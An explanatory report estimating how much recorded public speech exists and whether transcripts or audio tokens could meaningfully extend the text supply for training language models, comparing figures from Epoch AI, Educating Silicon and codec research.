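# How much recorded speech exists, and whether audio can extend the data supply for AI models

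## How recorded speech is measured against the supply of text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they can do by predicting text. In a stage called pretraining, developers gather a very large body of writing, and a computer adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until the model predicts well which piece of text comes next. Most of the writing comes from the public web. Between 2010 and 2024, the largest training sets more than doubled in an average year.

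Training sets are growing faster than people write new text. If the trend continues, they will at some point reach the text limit, where they use all the useful public text that people have written. This prospect has sent researchers looking for other sources of human language. Recorded speech is an obvious one, since video platforms, podcasts, broadcast archives and private voice messages hold an enormous amount of talk that nobody has written down. How much it would add is disputed. Some estimates put it at a few percent of the text supply, and others at about the same size as text. Some researchers care less about the amount than about the information in a voice that a transcript leaves out.

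### From hours to tokens

Language models process text in tokens, short strings of characters that average about three quarters of an English word. Recordings are measured in hours, but many of those hours contain music, game noise or silence, so a more useful unit is the speech hour, which is one hour of recording in which people talk.

A developer can use an hour of recorded speech for training by transcribing it with a speech recognition program and adding the transcript to the rest of the training text. Nothing else about the training has to change, but the transcript leaves out tone, timing and accent, and it contains the program's mistakes.

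The alternative is to keep the sound by using a neural codec, a learned program that compresses audio. The codec cuts the recording into short slices and replaces each slice with one or more codes from a fixed list. It can also rebuild the sound from these codes, which are called audio tokens. A language model can learn to predict the next audio token just as it predicts the next piece of text.

An hour of speech yields far fewer tokens when it is transcribed than when an audio codec encodes it. At 140 words a minute, an ordinary conversational pace, an hour holds 8,400 words. At three quarters of a word per token, the transcript is 11,200 tokens long, or about 3 tokens per second of speech. A codec that produces 100 audio tokens a second turns the same hour into 360,000 tokens.

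| Amount of speech | Words | Transcript tokens | Audio tokens (100 a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 8,400 | 11,200 | 360,000 |
| One million hours | 8.4 billion | 11.2 billion | 360 billion |
| One billion hours | 8.4 trillion | 11.2 trillion | 360 trillion |

The transcript column is fairly reliable. Assuming a speaking rate of 160 words a minute would raise its figures by a seventh, and counting 0.8 words to a token, as some researchers do, would lower them by about 6 percent. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty about how many hours of recorded speech exist.

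The total in the audio column depends on the token rate, which is an engineering choice. A codec that produces 50 tokens a second would halve the total for the same recordings. The 32-fold gap between the columns does not mean that a model can learn 32 times as much from the sound, because the extra tokens encode the same 8,400 words in fine detail, along with the voice, the room and the microphone. Some of that information is worth learning, and some of it is close to noise.

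### How much public text there is

The standard estimate of the text supply comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The effective stock excludes low-quality material and allows for useful repetition in training.

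Nobody can count the web directly, so Villalobos and colleagues started from the size of Google's index. They picked 100 words whose frequency they knew from a clean sample of web pages, then used the number of results Google reported for each to estimate that the index holds about 250 billion pages, with a plausible range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes. After simulating the uncertainty in each input, they estimated that the indexed web contains 510 trillion raw tokens, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

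Two corrections were then applied to the raw figure, one lowering it and the other raising it. Filtering experiments suggested that, after removing duplicates, developers can use only 10 to 40 percent of web text without hurting the model much. But a model can benefit from training on the same text more than once. Earlier experiments had put the maximum gain from repetition at 3 to 15 times the original data, and Villalobos and colleagues cut the top of that range to 5 because the last repeats waste a lot of computation. The two corrections nearly cancel, so the effective figure is not very far below the raw one.

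Raw hours of speech should be compared with the raw 510 trillion tokens of text, and the effective 300 trillion with speech that has been filtered and repeated in the same way. Matching the raw total for the indexed web would take about 46 billion hours of speech as transcripts, or 1.4 billion hours as audio tokens at 100 a second.

In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, but it revised that estimate after two findings. Carefully filtered web pages trained models better than hand-picked collections of books and papers, which multiplied the usable stock by about 5. Training on the same text more than once did little harm, which multiplied the stock by another 2 to 5. The supply of usable text therefore depends on developers' techniques as well as on how much people write.

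### Why the amount of data matters

A developer with a fixed budget of computation has to divide it between a larger model and more data. Compute-optimal training is the division that gives the lowest prediction error. For standard models, in which every parameter works on every token, the usual rule is about 20 training tokens per parameter. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so with $N$ parameters, $D$ tokens and $C$ operations in total:

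$$C = 6ND, \qquad D = 20N, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C = 0.3\,D^2$$

Data and model size grow together, and computation grows with the square of either. A training set $f$ times as large therefore supports about $f^2$ times the computation. Doubling the data supports four times the computation, and adding 5 percent supports about 10 percent more.

Villalobos and colleagues used this rule to estimate when training sets would become as large as the stock of text. They projected the growth of training sets partly from past trends and partly from the computation they expected developers to afford. Their median estimate was 2028, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032. At that point, a single training run would use around 400 trillion tokens (assuming some growth in the web by then) and about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations.

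Developers often train a smaller model on far more data than the compute-optimal rule prescribes, because a smaller model costs less to run for each user. Researchers call this overtraining. Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, was trained on about ten times the prescribed number of tokens per parameter. At a fixed amount of computation, overtraining by a factor of $k$ raises the need for data by the square root of $k$. The date when the stock of text runs out therefore depends as much on what developers think their users will pay for as on the size of the web. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers would use up the stock by 2027 if they overtrained their largest models fivefold, and by 2025 if they overtrained them a hundredfold.

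At this pace of growth, the date when training sets outgrow the stock of text also depends fairly little on the size of the stock. Epoch AI found in its September 2025 report, *AI in 2030*, that training sets for language models had grown 2.7-fold a year. The largest openly documented sets of 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens. At that rate, sets of that size would pass a stock of 300 trillion tokens in a little over three years, and doubling the stock would delay this by only about eight months. Villalobos and colleagues found a similar effect when they added closed social media platforms and private messages to their count. The total came to about 3,000 trillion tokens, several times the indexed web, but this delayed the date by only a year and a half.

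### How firmly the text limit binds in late 2026

In the 2025 report, Epoch AI still expected that training runs could use the entire stock of public text before 2030, and sooner with heavy overtraining. It did not expect this to stop the growth of AI, because developers could turn to other media and to synthetic data, meaning text that models produce. In August 2024, Epoch AI thought images, video and audio might triple the available data. A year later it said the increase could be tenfold or more, but warned that nobody has a clear way to equate such data with text.

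Pretraining has not stalled in the meantime. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its own progress, which its chief scientist presented in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The record tracks log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to the record, which covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

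This record is hard to reconcile with a shortage of text severe enough to halt pretraining, but it is weaker evidence about which data produced the gains. OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase, and a model can improve on that test through more code in the training mix, more computation or better methods, without new human prose. Raschka would have liked the same curve plotted against computation, which would have helped to separate these causes.

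Much of the recent progress has come from outside pretraining. In reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises or software with tests, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This takes good problems and a lot of computation, but little human text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems were used to generate trillions of tokens of training data for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near-doubling in the pace of improvement on the group's capability index to April 2024, roughly when developers took up this kind of training.

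According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly identical pretraining error but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Their improvement therefore did not come from better prediction of text.

The usefulness of synthetic data for ordinary prose is less certain. Models can produce plenty of it. By early 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. But no program can check an essay the way it can check a proof, and Villalobos and colleagues pointed to experiments in which models trained repeatedly on model output produced more uniform and less realistic results. Mixing in human text reduced the damage. Fresh human language, including speech, therefore has some value even where machine text is plentiful.

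Better algorithms have done the most to ease pressure on the text supply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discloses that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Under the compute-optimal rule, a run of that size calls for about 18 trillion tokens, or about 6 percent of the effective stock. Tenfold overtraining would raise this to about 58 trillion, or about a fifth of the stock. The rule is rough, particularly for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, and a developer with stricter standards than Epoch AI's would have less text to draw on. Even so, the margin is wide enough that the supply of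 general-purpose text probably does not constrain models of this size, though text in particular languages or fields could still run short.

Developers could also keep making progress for a while with a fixed supply of data by enlarging the model, which Villalobos and colleagues call undertraining. In their simplified calculation, the gains equal those from as much as a hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training before they level off.

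Text would run short for much larger training runs. In 2024 Epoch AI judged that a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations would be technically feasible by 2030, which is about two thousand times the computation used for most of the 2026 Claude models. A compute-optimal run of that size would need about 800 trillion tokens, roughly twice the effective stock of text that Villalobos and colleagues projected for 2028. A developer would need about 36 billion hours of speech to cover the missing 400 trillion tokens with transcripts alone, without repeating any of them.

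## The case that speech adds only a few percent

People talk slowly, so if the useful part of a recording is the words in it, an hour of speech yields only about 11,000 tokens, however large the video file is. Counted this way, all publicly available recorded speech amounts to a small fraction of the text that developers can already collect. The exact fraction depends on how many tokens a second of video is assumed to yield and how many of those seconds contain speech.

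### What a second of video is worth

In an appendix, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of video, mainly to check whether it could change their forecast for text. An earlier study had found that an image carries at least as much information as about 3 tokens of text, while the programs that encode images for AI models often use hundreds of tokens per image. The team had no direct way to convert images into text, so they used the geometric average of these extremes, about 30 tokens per image. They then assumed that each second of video is equivalent to one independent image.

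Users upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, which is about a trillion seconds a year. Villalobos and colleagues assumed ten years of uploads at this rate. YouTube accounts for about 7 percent of internet traffic, so they divided by 0.07 to cover the rest of the web. They report the result as 1,350 trillion tokens.

That figure does not follow from 30 tokens a second, which would give about 300 trillion tokens for YouTube alone and 4,000 trillion for the whole web. It follows from 10 tokens a second:

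$$\frac{9.46 \times 10^{12}\ \text{seconds} \times 10\ \text{tokens per second}}{0.07} \approx 1.35 \times 10^{15}\ \text{tokens}$$

The mismatch matters less than it might seem because training sets grow so fast. Even if developers could use video as fully as text, with training sets growing 2.7-fold a year, adding 1,350 trillion tokens to the 510 trillion on the indexed web would delay the text limit by only about 16 months. Adding 4,000 trillion would delay it by a little over two years.

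In a footnote to the appendix, Villalobos and colleagues allow that the useful information in videos may be "overwhelmingly in the spoken words". They reason that because people speak at 100 to 160 words a minute, a second of audio cannot hold more than 4 to 5 tokens. This limit is generous, since someone speaking 160 words a minute produces only about 3.6 tokens a second.

Assuming 3 tokens a second, the rate of ordinary conversation, instead of 10 lowers the estimate for all web video to about 400 trillion tokens. That is still most of the size of the indexed web, so the footnote alone does not reduce speech to a few percent of text. Getting a much smaller number requires arguing that most video contains no useful talk, or that there is far less video outside YouTube than the traffic figures imply.

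### How much public talk there is

The blog Educating Silicon made both of these corrections in 2024, in a survey of all the useful text in the world. It added up publicly available audio source by source, assumed 140 words a minute, and counted only the share of videos likely to contain useful speech (a quarter of those on YouTube). The total came to about 10 trillion words, or 13 trillion tokens, nearly nine tenths of it on YouTube and TikTok. That is about 1.2 billion hours of speech, a thirtieth of the 36 billion hours that a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations would need to make up its shortage of text.

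The total is also about a hundredth of the video estimate by Villalobos and colleagues, even though both calculations start from almost the same amount of YouTube, around 2.5 billion hours. Educating Silicon counts 3 tokens per second of video rather than 10, which accounts for a factor of about 3. It also leaves out videos without useful speech, which accounts for another factor of 4. The remaining factor of 7 or 8 comes from the rest of the web. Villalobos and colleagues multiplied their YouTube total by 14 to cover it, while the other sources on Educating Silicon's list do not quite double its YouTube total.

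This last gap is the hardest to judge. Traffic measures what people watch, which is a poor guide to how much material a site stores, and Villalobos and colleagues acknowledged that shares of traffic and shares of stored material might differ. A list of named platforms misses whatever nobody thought to include. Educating Silicon left Instagram's short videos out of its total, but noted that they might add 5 trillion tokens, bringing the total to 18 trillion, if Instagram is similar in scale to TikTok.

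The one-quarter share used for YouTube is also a judgement. In the sample of public videos that Educating Silicon relied on, 54 percent had spoken language in the first minute, but only 18 percent showed a person talking to the camera. Using 54 percent would raise the total for all public audio to about 21 trillion tokens. None of these changes brings the supply of speech close to that of text.

### How much time the speech would buy

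If a new source enlarges the data supply by a fraction $s$, and training sets grow by a factor of $g$ each year, the source postpones the text limit by

$$t = \frac{\ln(1+s)}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

Thirteen trillion tokens is about 4 percent of the effective stock of 300 trillion. At 2.7-fold annual growth, that extends the supply by 16 days. At 2.4-fold, the annual rate Villalobos and colleagues measured for 2010 to 2024, it extends the supply by 18 days.

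The comparison is somewhat skewed in both directions because it uses a nearly raw count of speech but an adjusted count of text. Educating Silicon's figure excludes videos that probably have no useful speech, but it overstates the supply of speech by including duplicates and dull material, and understates it by not counting repeated training on the same transcript.

One remedy is to compare raw speech with the indexed web's 510 trillion raw tokens, which lowers the addition to 2.5 percent. Another is to adjust the speech as Villalobos and colleagues adjusted the text, for quality and for a three- to fivefold gain from training on the same data repeatedly. Speech would then add 1 or 2 percent if only a tenth of the transcripts passed the quality filter. One could instead assume that all of them would pass, because the count already omits the worst material, and speech would then add 13 to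 22 percent.

| Assumption | Speech (trillion tokens) | Text (trillion tokens) | Addition to supply | Delay at 2.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech as counted, effective text | 13 | 300 | 4% | 16 days |
| Speech as counted, raw text | 13 | 510 | 2.5% | 9 days |
| A tenth of speech usable, with repetition | 4 to 6.5 | 300 | 1 to 2% | 5 to 8 days |
| All counted speech usable, with repetition | 39 to 65 | 300 | 13 to 22% | 45 to 72 days |

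"A few percent" is a reasonable central estimate, but the range runs from about 1 to about 20 percent. That estimate also depends on a large estimate of the text supply. Educating Silicon put the upper limit for high-quality public text in all languages at 100 to 200 trillion tokens, and the same speech would add 6.5 to 13 percent to that. Even the most favourable of these cases would extend the data supply by less than three months.

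### Larger estimates of speech

Even if every minute of video on YouTube were speech, it would amount to only 13 percent of the effective stock of text and would last about a month and a half. YouTube holds something like 200 billion minutes of video, which at 150 words a minute would be 30 trillion words, or 40 trillion tokens. People on AI forums have cited similar calculations as evidence that developers can turn to audio and video when they exhaust text. These calculations count music, game footage and silence as speech, so the result is better read as a ceiling for YouTube than as an estimate.

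A more careful case for transcription appeared after OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition program, in 2022. It assumed that only 5 percent of about 2 billion hours of YouTube was public and good enough to use. At 150 words a minute and two tokens per word, this gave 1.8 trillion tokens. That is far below Educating Silicon's number, but it still seemed large, because one estimate at the time put the world's supply of high-quality text at about 3.2 trillion tokens, which the transcripts would have increased by more than half.

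The same transcripts add only 0.6 percent to 300 trillion tokens of text. Early enthusiasm for transcription and later scepticism therefore differ mostly because the estimate of text has risen about a hundredfold. If the newer estimate proved much too high, for instance because developers set stricter standards for quality, speech would look important again.

The early case for transcription also cited its low cost, and that point still holds. In one early trial, running Whisper on a single rented processor cost about $20 per thousand hours of audio. At that price, transcribing the selected part of YouTube would have cost just under $2 million, and transcribing all 1.2 billion speech hours in Educating Silicon's count would cost about $24 million. A developer who can obtain the recordings may well find transcription worthwhile, even if it adds only a few percent to the data supply.

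All of these figures cover only public recordings, a tiny part of what people say. In one recent year, telephone users in the United Kingdom talked for 227 billion minutes, enough for about 42 trillion tokens, or three times the total for public audio worldwide. Educating Silicon estimated that people exchange about 115 trillion words a day in all forms of communication. The estimate for speech is low because people record and publish so little of it. It would not hold for a government or company that could record private conversations on a large scale.

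### The million hours behind GPT-4

At least one leading developer seems to have tried transcription early. In April 2024 the New York Times reported that OpenAI had used Whisper to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4, its leading model at the time. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Transcribed 1 Million Hours of YouTube Videos to Train GPT-4* summarised the report, including the allegation that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally helped collect the videos. According to *Longtime AI critic Gary Marcus sees a ‘Shakespearean tragedy’* (Confino, 2024), OpenAI had run short of data around 2021 and went ahead with the transcription after employees discussed whether YouTube's rules allowed it.

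Neither company confirmed the story. OpenAI did not answer Confino's specific questions about YouTube but said it used "numerous sources including publicly available data". A spokesperson for Google, which owns YouTube, said the company had "seen unconfirmed reports".

If the report is right, the transcripts were a very small part of GPT-4's training text. A million hours of speech comes to about 11 billion tokens. OpenAI has not published the size of the training set, but a speculative estimate by Epoch AI, quoted in Educating Silicon, puts the unique text at about 5 trillion words, or 6.5 trillion tokens. The estimate assumes that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, a figure from unconfirmed reports, and that training went through the text twice. The YouTube transcripts would then be less than 0.2 percent of the unique text, or less than 1 percent if "more than a million" hours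 meant five million.

The share would have looked larger when OpenAI made the decision. Its previous large model, GPT-3, had trained on 300 billion tokens, and 11 billion is nearly 4 percent of that. But OpenAI probably wanted examples of people talking, since it is hard to believe that a company would take a legal risk for 4 percent more of the same kind of text. Web pages contain much less unscripted conversation than exposition, and a company building a chatbot had an obvious use for conversation. Sceptics who doubt that transcription can add much text agree that transcripts are useful as examples of spoken conversation.

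The episode is weaker evidence about what a much larger effort could achieve. A million hours is less than a thousandth of the public speech that Educating Silicon counted. It is unclear from the press reports why OpenAI stopped there. The next million hours may have been difficult to collect or less useful, or the company may have found enough text elsewhere.

### Whether a transcript is worth as much as a web page

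There are reasons to think a transcript token is worth less than a token of written text, although every calculation so far has treated them as equal. The rule that links data to computation comes from experiments in which researchers trained models on larger and smaller samples of the same mixture. A sample ten times as large held ten times as much code, mathematics and medical writing. Adding transcripts changes the mixture. A model that already knows English well may learn from them mainly how people talk on YouTube, while its programming hardly improves, because people rarely read code aloud.

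Transcription errors make this worse. Speech recognition programs rely partly on how likely each word is, so they tend to fail on rare names, technical terms and jargon, the words a language model has most to learn from. Early users of Whisper also found that it did poorly on slang, heavy accents and unclear speech, so bulk transcription could leave some groups of speakers poorly represented.

A second discount applies to speech that repeats existing text. An audiobook adds nothing for a developer who has the book, and a newsreader's script may already be on the broadcaster's website. But many lectures, interviews and panel discussions contain explanations that nobody has written down in the same form. Educating Silicon did not estimate how much public speech is of each kind. Web text also contains duplicates, which the text estimates do not always remove. FineWeb, a filtered collection of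 English web pages, holds 15 trillion tokens, but only 3 to 4 trillion remain once all duplicates are removed. A fair comparison would treat duplicates the same way in speech and text.

Instead of adding transcripts, a developer can train a model on good text again. Villalobos and colleagues cite an experiment on web pages in which the best result came from keeping about a tenth of the original data, and adding the rest seemed to bring no benefit over repeating that tenth. If an average transcript resembles the discarded pages, a developer gains nothing by including it. Recordings add to the supply only if training on them helps more than another pass through the best text.

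People who build speech models have run into the same problem. *MOSS-Speech* (2025), which describes a model that listens and replies in speech without converting it to text in between, refers to the "low knowledge density inherent in natural speech corpora". To compensate, its developers used a speech synthesiser to turn high-quality written text into audio for the training data. Their remark is a practitioner's judgement without a measurement to support it, but their return to written text for knowledge is telling because they have a direct interest in recorded speech.

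*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an 8-terabyte collection of public domain and openly licensed text for training language models, gives a more favourable picture of selected speech. Its compilers hand-picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels for original material with plenty of talk, and transcribed 1.1 million videos with Whisper. The videos total more than 470,000 hours and average about 26 minutes each, compared with 10 minutes across YouTube. At an ordinary speaking pace, their transcripts contain about 5 billion tokens, roughly a quarter of one percent of the collection.

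The compilers evidently thought these transcripts were worth the effort, but their method for weighting sources probably could not test that. They trained a separate model on each source for 28 billion tokens and gave more weight to the sources that produced better models. They did this only for sources that would be repeated fewer than four times, which means sources with more than 7 billion tokens. The YouTube transcripts would be smaller than that unless the speakers averaged more than 185 words a minute. The compilers assumed that smaller sources were of high quality.

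The results suggest that speech might help with everyday common sense. Models trained on *The Common Pile* did well on tests of scientific and scholarly knowledge, but lagged behind models trained on ordinary web pages on tests of common sense, including HellaSwag. Other researchers had found that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on material such as personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports, which the collection mostly lacks. YouTube has many videos of people explaining how to do everyday things, such as repair a bicycle or cook a meal. But the transcripts' share, a quarter of one percent, is too small for the overall scores to show whether such videos would close the gap.

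A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the transcripts and one with the same number of tokens from repeated text. The compilers ran a similar test on another part of the collection, removing a set of question-answering and classification tasks and training again. Most scores barely changed, and only the HellaSwag score fell noticeably. The same experiment with a few hundred billion tokens of transcripts would show whether the 13 trillion tokens of public speech are more or less useful than one would expect from their number.

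## The case that audio is a stock as large as text

Counting recordings in audio tokens instead of transcript tokens gives a far larger stock. Epoch AI counted this way in an August 2024 study of how large training runs could become by 2030, and estimated the stock of public audio at 50 to 100 trillion tokens, "not far from text and image estimates".

"Not far" is a loose comparison, because a hundred trillion tokens is a third of the effective stock of text and a fifth of the raw indexed web. The stock of audio is as large as that of text only if it includes the soundtracks of online videos, which Epoch AI deliberately left out.

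### From seconds of sound to tokens

Epoch AI started from 500 billion to 1 trillion seconds (about 140 to 280 million hours) of unique public audio, much of it podcasts. It then considered how many bits a computer needs to store each second of sound. Neural codecs could use fewer than 1,500 bits per second and still compete with conventional formats that use many more.

Turning those bits into text tokens requires an exchange rate. A language model picks each text token from a fixed vocabulary, and Epoch AI took a typical vocabulary to have 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, entries. Picking out one entry takes 16 bits, so

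$$\frac{1{,}500\ \text{bits per second}}{16\ \text{bits per token}} \approx 94\ \text{text-equivalent tokens per second}$$

Some newer vocabularies are twice that size, so each token takes 17 bits and the rate falls to 88 tokens a second. Both rates fit Epoch AI's "under 100". At 100 tokens a second, 500 billion to 1 trillion seconds come to 50 to 100 trillion tokens.

Adding 100 trillion tokens to an effective text stock of 300 trillion makes the data supply a third larger, which supports about 1.8 times the computation under the compute-optimal rule. With training sets growing 2.7-fold a year, the added tokens postpone the text limit by three to four months, or by less than two months at the lower figure of 50 trillion. Epoch AI also concluded from its own numbers that audio "would probably not extend the stock of data by a large factor".

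### The missing soundtracks

Epoch AI also counted about 10 trillion seconds of video on the web, most of it with sound. It left these soundtracks out of its audio total mainly because it had already counted the videos, which overlap a good deal with their soundtracks. It also noted that many speech recordings, such as audiobooks, exist as text.

Avoiding double counting makes sense when adding up every kind of media, but it matters less to a developer who wants speech, because pictures of a lecture rarely convey what the lecturer says. That developer can discard the pictures and keep the sound. Ten trillion seconds of sound at 100 tokens per second is 1,000 trillion tokens, about twice the indexed web.

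Not all of that sound is speech. Educating Silicon estimates that there are 1.2 billion hours of speech, which would yield 13 trillion tokens as transcripts or about 430 trillion as audio. Even counting only speech, audio exceeds the effective stock of text.

| Audio counted, at 100 tokens a second | Tokens (trillion) | Computation supported, compared with text alone | Delay at 2.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
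| Epoch AI's low figure | 50 | 1.4 times | 2 months |
| Epoch AI's high figure | 100 | 1.8 times | 3.5 months |
| Public speech, including soundtracks | 430 | 6 times | 11 months |
| Epoch AI's high figure plus all soundtracks | 1,100 | 22 times | 19 months |

The total for soundtracks could be larger still. Villalobos and colleagues multiplied their YouTube total by 14 because YouTube accounts for 7 percent of internet traffic. The August 2024 study cites the same share as a reason to think that the rest of the web adds little video.

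The study's values for audio and video are also inconsistent. It counts a second of video as 22 tokens, a figure taken from an efficient image encoder, and a second of audio as up to 100. By these values, a video's soundtrack alone could contain more than four times as many tokens as the whole video. If a second of audio also counted as 22 tokens, Epoch AI's estimate of the audio stock would fall to between 11 and 22 trillion tokens.

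### Audio within the total for all media

About 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video add roughly 400 trillion tokens, at 22 tokens per image or second of video. With text and audio included, the central estimates total about twice the indexed web, although the study's summary refers to "plausibly tripling" the data.

Epoch AI also ran a simulation that allowed for uncertainty in the size of each stock, its quality, the number of useful repetitions and the efficiency of the encoding. It gave a range of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion effective tokens by 2030, enough for training runs of 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> operations. To illustrate the top of the range, Epoch AI combined 2,000 trillion tokens of text with 4,000 trillion of images and video. It assumed that this total doubles by 2030, filters remove 80 percent of it, and developers train on the remainder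 ten times. The simulation covered text, images and video but had no separate term for audio, so its range is of little use for estimating what audio could add.

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of "10x or more" for all non-text media assumes that developers keep converting media into tokens as they do now. It also depends on training with such data improving valuable abilities by a commensurate amount. Epoch AI had some doubt about this, noting that models still did worse than people on image questions that were simpler than those in text-only tests. It expected developers to use much more non-text data in the near term, but was unsure whether they would continue beyond that.

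The report gives no separate share for audio. Increasing 300 trillion tokens tenfold requires another 2,700 trillion, and the audio in the 2024 estimate would supply at most 4 percent of that. Including all the soundtracks would raise that share to about 40 percent.

### How much of the sound is information

The main objection to these totals concerns the rate used to convert seconds of audio into tokens. The 500 billion to 1 trillion seconds in Epoch AI's estimate yield only 1.5 to 3 trillion tokens when transcribed at 3 tokens a second, a rate Epoch AI itself used in a footnote on transcribing podcasts. The roughly thirtyfold gap between those figures and the totals comes entirely from the conversion rate.

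A count based on storage also depends on how well the sound is compressed. Uncompressed stereo on a compact disc takes about 1.4 million bits a second. At 16 bits per token, that is 88,000 tokens a second, and the same podcasts would contain far more tokens than all the text ever written. Nobody would accept that figure as a measure of training data. A codec that uses 1,500 bits a second has removed most of the waste, but it is impossible to tell from the bit rate alone how much is left.

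Speech carries roughly 39 bits of information a second, according to the best-known estimate, published by Coupé, Oh, Dediu and Pellegrino in *Science Advances* in 2019. As CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019) explains, the team recorded ten native speakers of each of 17 languages reading 15 short texts aloud. They multiplied the syllables spoken per second by the average information per syllable, which is higher when syllables are harder to guess from the one before. Spanish speakers produced more syllables per second than Vietnamese speakers, but each syllable carried less information, and the product was roughly the same in every language.

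The codec in Epoch AI's estimate uses up to 38 times as many bits as the linguistic content of speech, which is 39 bits a second. At 16 bits per token, that content comes to 2.4 tokens a second, close to the 3 tokens a second of a transcript, so two quite different methods give similar figures.

But the figure of 39 bits a second depends on the method. *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* (2026) defines the rate as the number of units per second multiplied by the bits per unit. Nobody knows the true probability of each unit, so researchers estimate the bits with a predictive model, and a better predictor gives a lower number. Coupé and colleagues predicted each syllable only from the one before it, while a listener who follows the whole sentence can guess far more. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications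 and Human Spoken Language* (2025) compares the 39 bits with an estimate by Bergey and DeDeo of about 13 bits a second at the level of words.

Prediction lowers the bit count for written text as well. At 13 bits and 3 tokens a second, a transcript token carries about 4 bits of new information, although storing it takes 16. A strict comparison would therefore also exclude the part of the codec's output that a good model could predict. The remaining bits still wouldn't measure how useful the sound is, because noise is unpredictable and so counts as information in this mathematical sense. A language model could learn almost nothing from a recording of rain, even if the recording filled every bit the codec offers.

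Some speech-model developers count more than just the words in speech. *What Makes a Good Speech Tokenizer for LLM-Centric Speech Generation?* (2025) estimates that a second of speech usually holds no more than about 20 text tokens' worth of content, though systems typically turn it into several hundred tokens. At 20 tokens a second, Epoch AI's audio stock would hold 10 to 20 trillion tokens. The 20-token rate is a rule of thumb, but it seems a more reasonable allowance for everything in a voice than a codec's full bit rate.

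### What the voice adds to the words

Supporters of the larger count can reply that words are only part of what people communicate. A flat "great" and an enthusiastic one have the same transcript. Traffic noise or an echo also lets a listener infer where a conversation takes place.

*What Do Prosody and Text Convey?* (Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) measured part of what the voice adds to the words. Prosody is the melody of speech, including its pitch, tempo and loudness. The team trained models to identify sarcasm in television comedies, and emotions and questions in podcasts. Some models received the text of a single sentence and others received the audio. For questions, the text had no punctuation. The team calculated how much each source reduced uncertainty about the correct label. Audio carried more than ten times as much information as text about sarcasm and emotion. It carried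 2.4 times as much about questions, which English usually marks by word order.

The amounts are small in absolute terms. The sound of a sentence added 0.20 bits about sarcasm, 0.46 bits about emotion and 0.38 bits about whether it was a question, beyond the information in its text. These add up to about one bit, while a five-second sentence takes up 7,500 bits at the rate Epoch AI assumed.

The labels were coarse, which limits how much information such a test can detect. A yes-or-no label holds at most one bit, and the emotion data had only ten categories. Voices also reveal age, accent, hesitation and much else that the team did not test. But a hundred more features, each carrying a similar amount of information, would add only about 35 bits to the sentence, less than 1 percent of what the codec stores.

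There are also reasons to expect less. Yadavalli and colleagues gave the models one sentence at a time and pointed out that earlier lines of dialogue would help a reader recognise sarcasm. *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text* (Wolf, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) found that the words predict much, though not all, of a speaker's loudness, pauses and pitch. The voice does carry information that a transcript lacks, and some of it may be valuable, but the measurements don't support treating that information as thirty times the content of the words.

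### Better codecs shrink the stock

The audio count depends on compression, so it falls whenever engineers build a better codec. EnCodec, which Meta released in 2022, can run at 1,500 bits a second, producing 150 codes of 10 bits each. Mimi, a later codec from the French laboratory Kyutai, runs at about 825. Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2026), in *ZipCodec*, got down to 800 bits while also improving the sound. They used a speech recognition program to compare the words in original and rebuilt English recordings, and found a mismatch of 2.8 percent for ZipCodec and 8.1 percent for EnCodec at 1,500 bits.

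Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TaDiCodec*, compressed speech to 87.5 bits a second, but their decoder, which rebuilds the sound, also receives the transcript and can use a short sample of the original speech. So the audio tokens mainly need to store how the words sounded. In versions without the transcript, errors rose sharply, to more than 10 percent of words even at twice the token rate.

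| Representation | Bits a second | Text-equivalent tokens a second | Tokens in 1 trillion seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 1,500 | 94 | 94 trillion |
| Mimi | 825 | 52 | 52 trillion |
| ZipCodec | 800 | 50 | 50 trillion |
| TaDiCodec with transcript | 136 | 8.5 | 8.5 trillion |
| Transcript alone | 48 | 3 | 3 trillion |

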